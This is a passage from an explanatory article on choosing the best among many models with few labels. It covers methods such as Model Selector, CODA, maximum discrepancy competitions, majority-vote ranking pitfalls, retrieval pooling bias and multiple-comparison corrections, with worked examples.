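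In tests on 18 collections containing more than 1,500 models, Model Selector needed up to 94% fewer labels than the strongest competing method to find the best model in every repetition. When a model within 1 point of the best was good enough, it needed up to 72% fewer, but on three of the collections it needed 6% to 24% more. The worst result came on a dataset that differed greatly from the models' training data. For that dataset ε was 0.5, which gives right and wrong answers the same weight and makes the selection random.

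Model Selector returns only a likely winner. It picks the items that best divide the leading models instead of drawing items at random, so weighting the results can't give an unbiased estimate of the gap between models. With only two models, every disagreement is equally informative, so all disagreements tie for selection. If the evaluator breaks these ties at random, the checked items are a random sample of the disagreements, and the bias disappears.

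*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed method called CODA. For each model, CODA keeps a table of how often that model mistakes one category for another. A model might be excellent at recognising foxes but often mistake wolves for dogs, so a label on one wolf also changes CODA's estimate of the model's accuracy on other likely wolves. Each table starts with estimates based partly on comparing the model's answers with the consensus of all the models. CODA then calculates each model's probability of being the best, selects the item whose label is expected to give the most information about which model is best, and updates the tables once that item is labelled.

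CODA beat five other methods on 18 of 26 tasks. Kay and colleagues report that it cut the labels needed to find the best model by more than 70% compared with the previous best method, and more than half the time it got within 1 point of the best model with fewer than 25 labels. But on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, the models it chose over the first 100 labels lost about six times as much accuracy as those chosen by random sampling. CODA had assumed that the two answers were more evenly balanced than they were, and at one stage it chose a model that gave the same answer to every question. Labels correct such an assumption slowly because, by default, each one counts as a hundredth of an observation, while the starting table counts as at least four observations per category. CODA also identifies a likely winner but doesn't give an unbiased estimate of the gap between systems.

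Durmazkeser and colleagues adapted Model Selector's approach to language models. Their method labels the item on which the models most likely to be best give the least similar outputs. After each label, it updates each model's probability of being best according to how closely the model's output resembles the reference answer. In their tests, it needed up to 82% fewer labels than the strongest competing method to find the best model. Like Model Selector, it identifies only the best model.

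### The maximum discrepancy competition

The rule that Feng and colleagues used to choose writing tasks for language models comes from a competition between image classifiers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *I Am Going MAD*, compared 11 classifiers on 168,000 unlabeled photos. For each of the 55 pairs, they selected 30 photos on which both classifiers were confident and their answers were far apart in meaning. Mistaking a chihuahua for another breed of dog counts as a small difference, and mistaking it for a watermelon counts as a large one.

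This gave 1,650 photos. Five graduate students judged whether each photo contained what either classifier had named, which is much easier than choosing among 1,000 categories. Exactly one classifier was right on 53.5% of the photos and neither was right on 13.6%. Both were right on 32.9%, which is possible because a photo can show two things. For each pair of classifiers, the researchers calculated the ratio of their accuracies on that pair's photos, then combined the ratios into one ranking.

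That ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with the ranking by accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test. The two rankings needn't match, since the competition deliberately uses extreme cases. One classifier fell from third place to seventh, which may reflect a real weakness on unusual photos but is little evidence of how it does on ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues say that the method can't measure absolute performance. It also doesn't give an unbiased estimate of the gap between classifiers, because the 30 photos are the most extreme disagreements and not a random sample of them.

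The number of labels depends on the number of pairs of systems, not on the size of the pool, so the method suits very large pools. In a pool of 2,000, it can take more labels than labeling every disagreement. At 30 labels per pair, comparing ten systems would take up to 1,350 labels, while labeling all 803 disagreements in the earlier example gives every gap exactly.

### When the majority is wrong

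With many systems, the most common answer can serve as a guess at the right one. *Measuring Discrimination to Boost Comparative Testing for Multiple Deep Learning Models* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses this guess to choose which items to label. The method scores each model by how often it matches the majority and takes the top and bottom 27% of models. An item gets a high score if many top models and few bottom models match the majority on it. People then label a random selection from the highest-scoring quarter of the items, and the models are ranked by their accuracy on those labels.

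On three sets of small images and 80 models, this ranked the models better than random sampling did. On CIFAR-10, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.87 with the true ranking, compared with 0.71 for random sampling. The majority was right on 86% to 99% of the images, which helped.

The method can fail if several systems are related. Suppose C, D and E come from the same family, F doesn't, and all four answer 100 questions. On five questions, C, D and E give the same wrong answer and F is right. The systems share no other errors.

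| System | Shared errors | Errors of its own | True accuracy | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 5 | 8 | 87% | 92% |
| D | 5 | 9 | 86% | 91% |
| E | 5 | 10 | 85% | 90% |
| F | 0 | 10 | 90% | 85% |

F is the most accurate system, but scoring against the majority answer ranks it last. Whether labeling can correct this depends on which questions are labeled. The systems disagree on 42 questions, and labeling all of them puts F first, 3 points ahead of C. Labeling a random sample of the 42 gives the right estimate on average, but a lead this small could easily be missed if the sample is too small.

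Labeling the items that Meng and colleagues' rule chooses doesn't help. With four systems, C is the top group and F is the bottom group. The highest-scoring items are the 15 on which C matches the majority and F doesn't. These are the five shared errors and the ten questions that only F gets wrong. Ten items that C and F both get right make up the rest of the quarter. C is right on 20 of these 25 items and F on 15. The eight questions that only C gets wrong have the lowest score, so the evaluator never labels them. F stays last even if the evaluator labels all 25 items correctly.

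The damage also lasts if a method counts agreement with the majority as evidence and then adds labels to it. Suppose the starting figures of 92% for C and 85% for F count as much as 20 labels. F would then typically overtake C only after about 47 labels on random questions. If the starting figures count as much as 43 labels or more, F stays behind even when all 100 questions have labels. An evaluator who accepts any answer that three of the four systems share would never find the five shared errors.

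Real models show the same kind of failure. *LaF* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) tested Meng and colleagues' method on distorted images of handwritten digits. With the strongest version of one distortion, ranking models on randomly chosen labelled images gave a correlation of 0.96 with the true order. Meng and colleagues' method also used true labels, but its correlation was −0.65, closer to a reversed order than to the true one.

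Hu and colleagues' own method, LaF, uses no labels. It starts from the majority answers and estimates each model's ability and each item's difficulty. On a set of Amazon reviews it reached a correlation of 0.80, while Meng and colleagues' method reached 0.48 with 180 labels. But on the distorted digits, LaF's correlation was −0.45. Hu and colleagues found that most of its good rankings came when the models' average accuracy was above 50%. The example with C, D, E and F suggests that high accuracy is not enough to prevent bad rankings if the models are related.

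### A system that arrives late

Suppose the evaluator has labeled all 300 disagreements between A and B and now wants to add a third system, G. If each question has one right answer, the evaluator can use the existing labels to grade G on those 300 items. Say G gets 130 right and A gets 150. But G also gives a different answer on 100 of the 1,700 unchecked items, where A and B agree. Suppose G is right on 60 of these, A and B are right on 30, and all three are wrong on 10.

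| What the evaluator does with the 100 new disagreements | G's accuracy minus A's |
|---|---|
| Counts G as wrong and A as right | −6.0 points |
| Counts them as ties | −1.0 point |
| Labels them | +0.5 points |

Only the last row is correct. The first option penalizes G for every answer that neither A nor B gave, including the 60 that improved on theirs. Labeling the 100 items takes less work than starting again, and each added system usually needs fewer new labels as the group grows. In the example with independent departures, an eleventh system would add about 60 items to the 803. The maximum discrepancy competition, however, compares each new system with every earlier one on new photos, so a twelfth classifier would need 330 more photos.

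Search-engine researchers have faced this problem for decades. In the first test collections, people judged every document for every query, which became impractical as collections grew. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) recounts how TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, introduced pooling, in which people judge only the documents that at least one participating system ranks near the top. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021) explains why a random sample of documents would be little use: relevant documents are so rare that a sample small enough for people to judge would be expected to contain none.

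Evaluators usually count unjudged documents as irrelevant. According to *How Discriminative Are Your Qrels?* (2023), this does little harm if the judged lists are deep enough and the systems diverse enough to have found most of the relevant documents. But a later system that searches in a new way may find relevant documents that nobody has judged, and it gets no credit for them.

Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, measured this penalty with 11 search systems from six families. For each family, they removed the judgments on documents that only that family had found and counted those documents as irrelevant. Across four datasets, this reversed the order of 19 pairs of systems. Ten of the reversals were on a collection of COVID-19 research and none were on a set of everyday questions, where the families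 found more of the same documents. Judging the unjudged documents corrected all 19 reversals.

Completing the judgments was feasible because an AI model made them and the systems' results overlapped. Judging each system separately would have taken 1.9 million judgments, but pooling their results reduced that to about 650,000.

Choosing documents more cleverly doesn't solve the problem. Nelson and colleagues cite work by Carterette and colleagues (2006) on saving judgments by actively selecting which documents to judge. But *Unbiased Comparative Evaluation of Ranking Functions* (2016) warns that fixed rules for choosing the documents that separate two systems are as biased against new systems as pooling is. It recommends sampling documents at random with known probabilities, so that later comparisons can reuse the judgments.

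If the evaluator has already labeled a random audit sample of 100 of the 1,700 items on which A and B agree, they can estimate G's gap to A without any new labels. Each sampled item stands for 17, and the weighted estimate is unbiased. But G would differ from A and B on only about six of the 100, so the standard error is about 1.9 points. That could be enough to detect a large gap between G and A, but for a close comparison the evaluator has to label the new disagreements, which is possible only if they kept A's and B's outputs.

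### Testing many pairs

Each extra pair tested adds another chance of mistaking luck for a real difference. If ten systems are equally accurate and the evaluator tests all 45 pairs at the 5% level, about two pairs will appear to differ on average.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 45 pairs, a p-value has to be below 0.05/45, or about 0.0011, which keeps the chance of making any false claim to at most 5%. A's lead over B, with a p-value of about 0.0001, would still be significant. Holm's version has the same guarantee and finds every difference that Bonferroni finds, and sometimes more. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/45, the next smallest with 0.05/44 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. Both versions remain valid even though the 45 tests share labels.

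With the stricter threshold, the evaluator would need about 2,200 items instead of 1,040 for an 80% chance of detecting A's 3-point lead, and the number of adjudications for that pair would rise in proportion. An evaluator who decides beforehand to compare nine new systems only with the current one has nine tests, so the threshold is 0.0056. But someone who first looks at the results and then compares the leader with the other nine should still correct for all 45 pairs, because any of the ten could have led by luck.

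A single test of whether all ten systems are equal doesn't replace the pairwise tests. Sawade and colleagues point out that it can give a significant result just because one system is clearly the worst, which doesn't help anyone choose the best.
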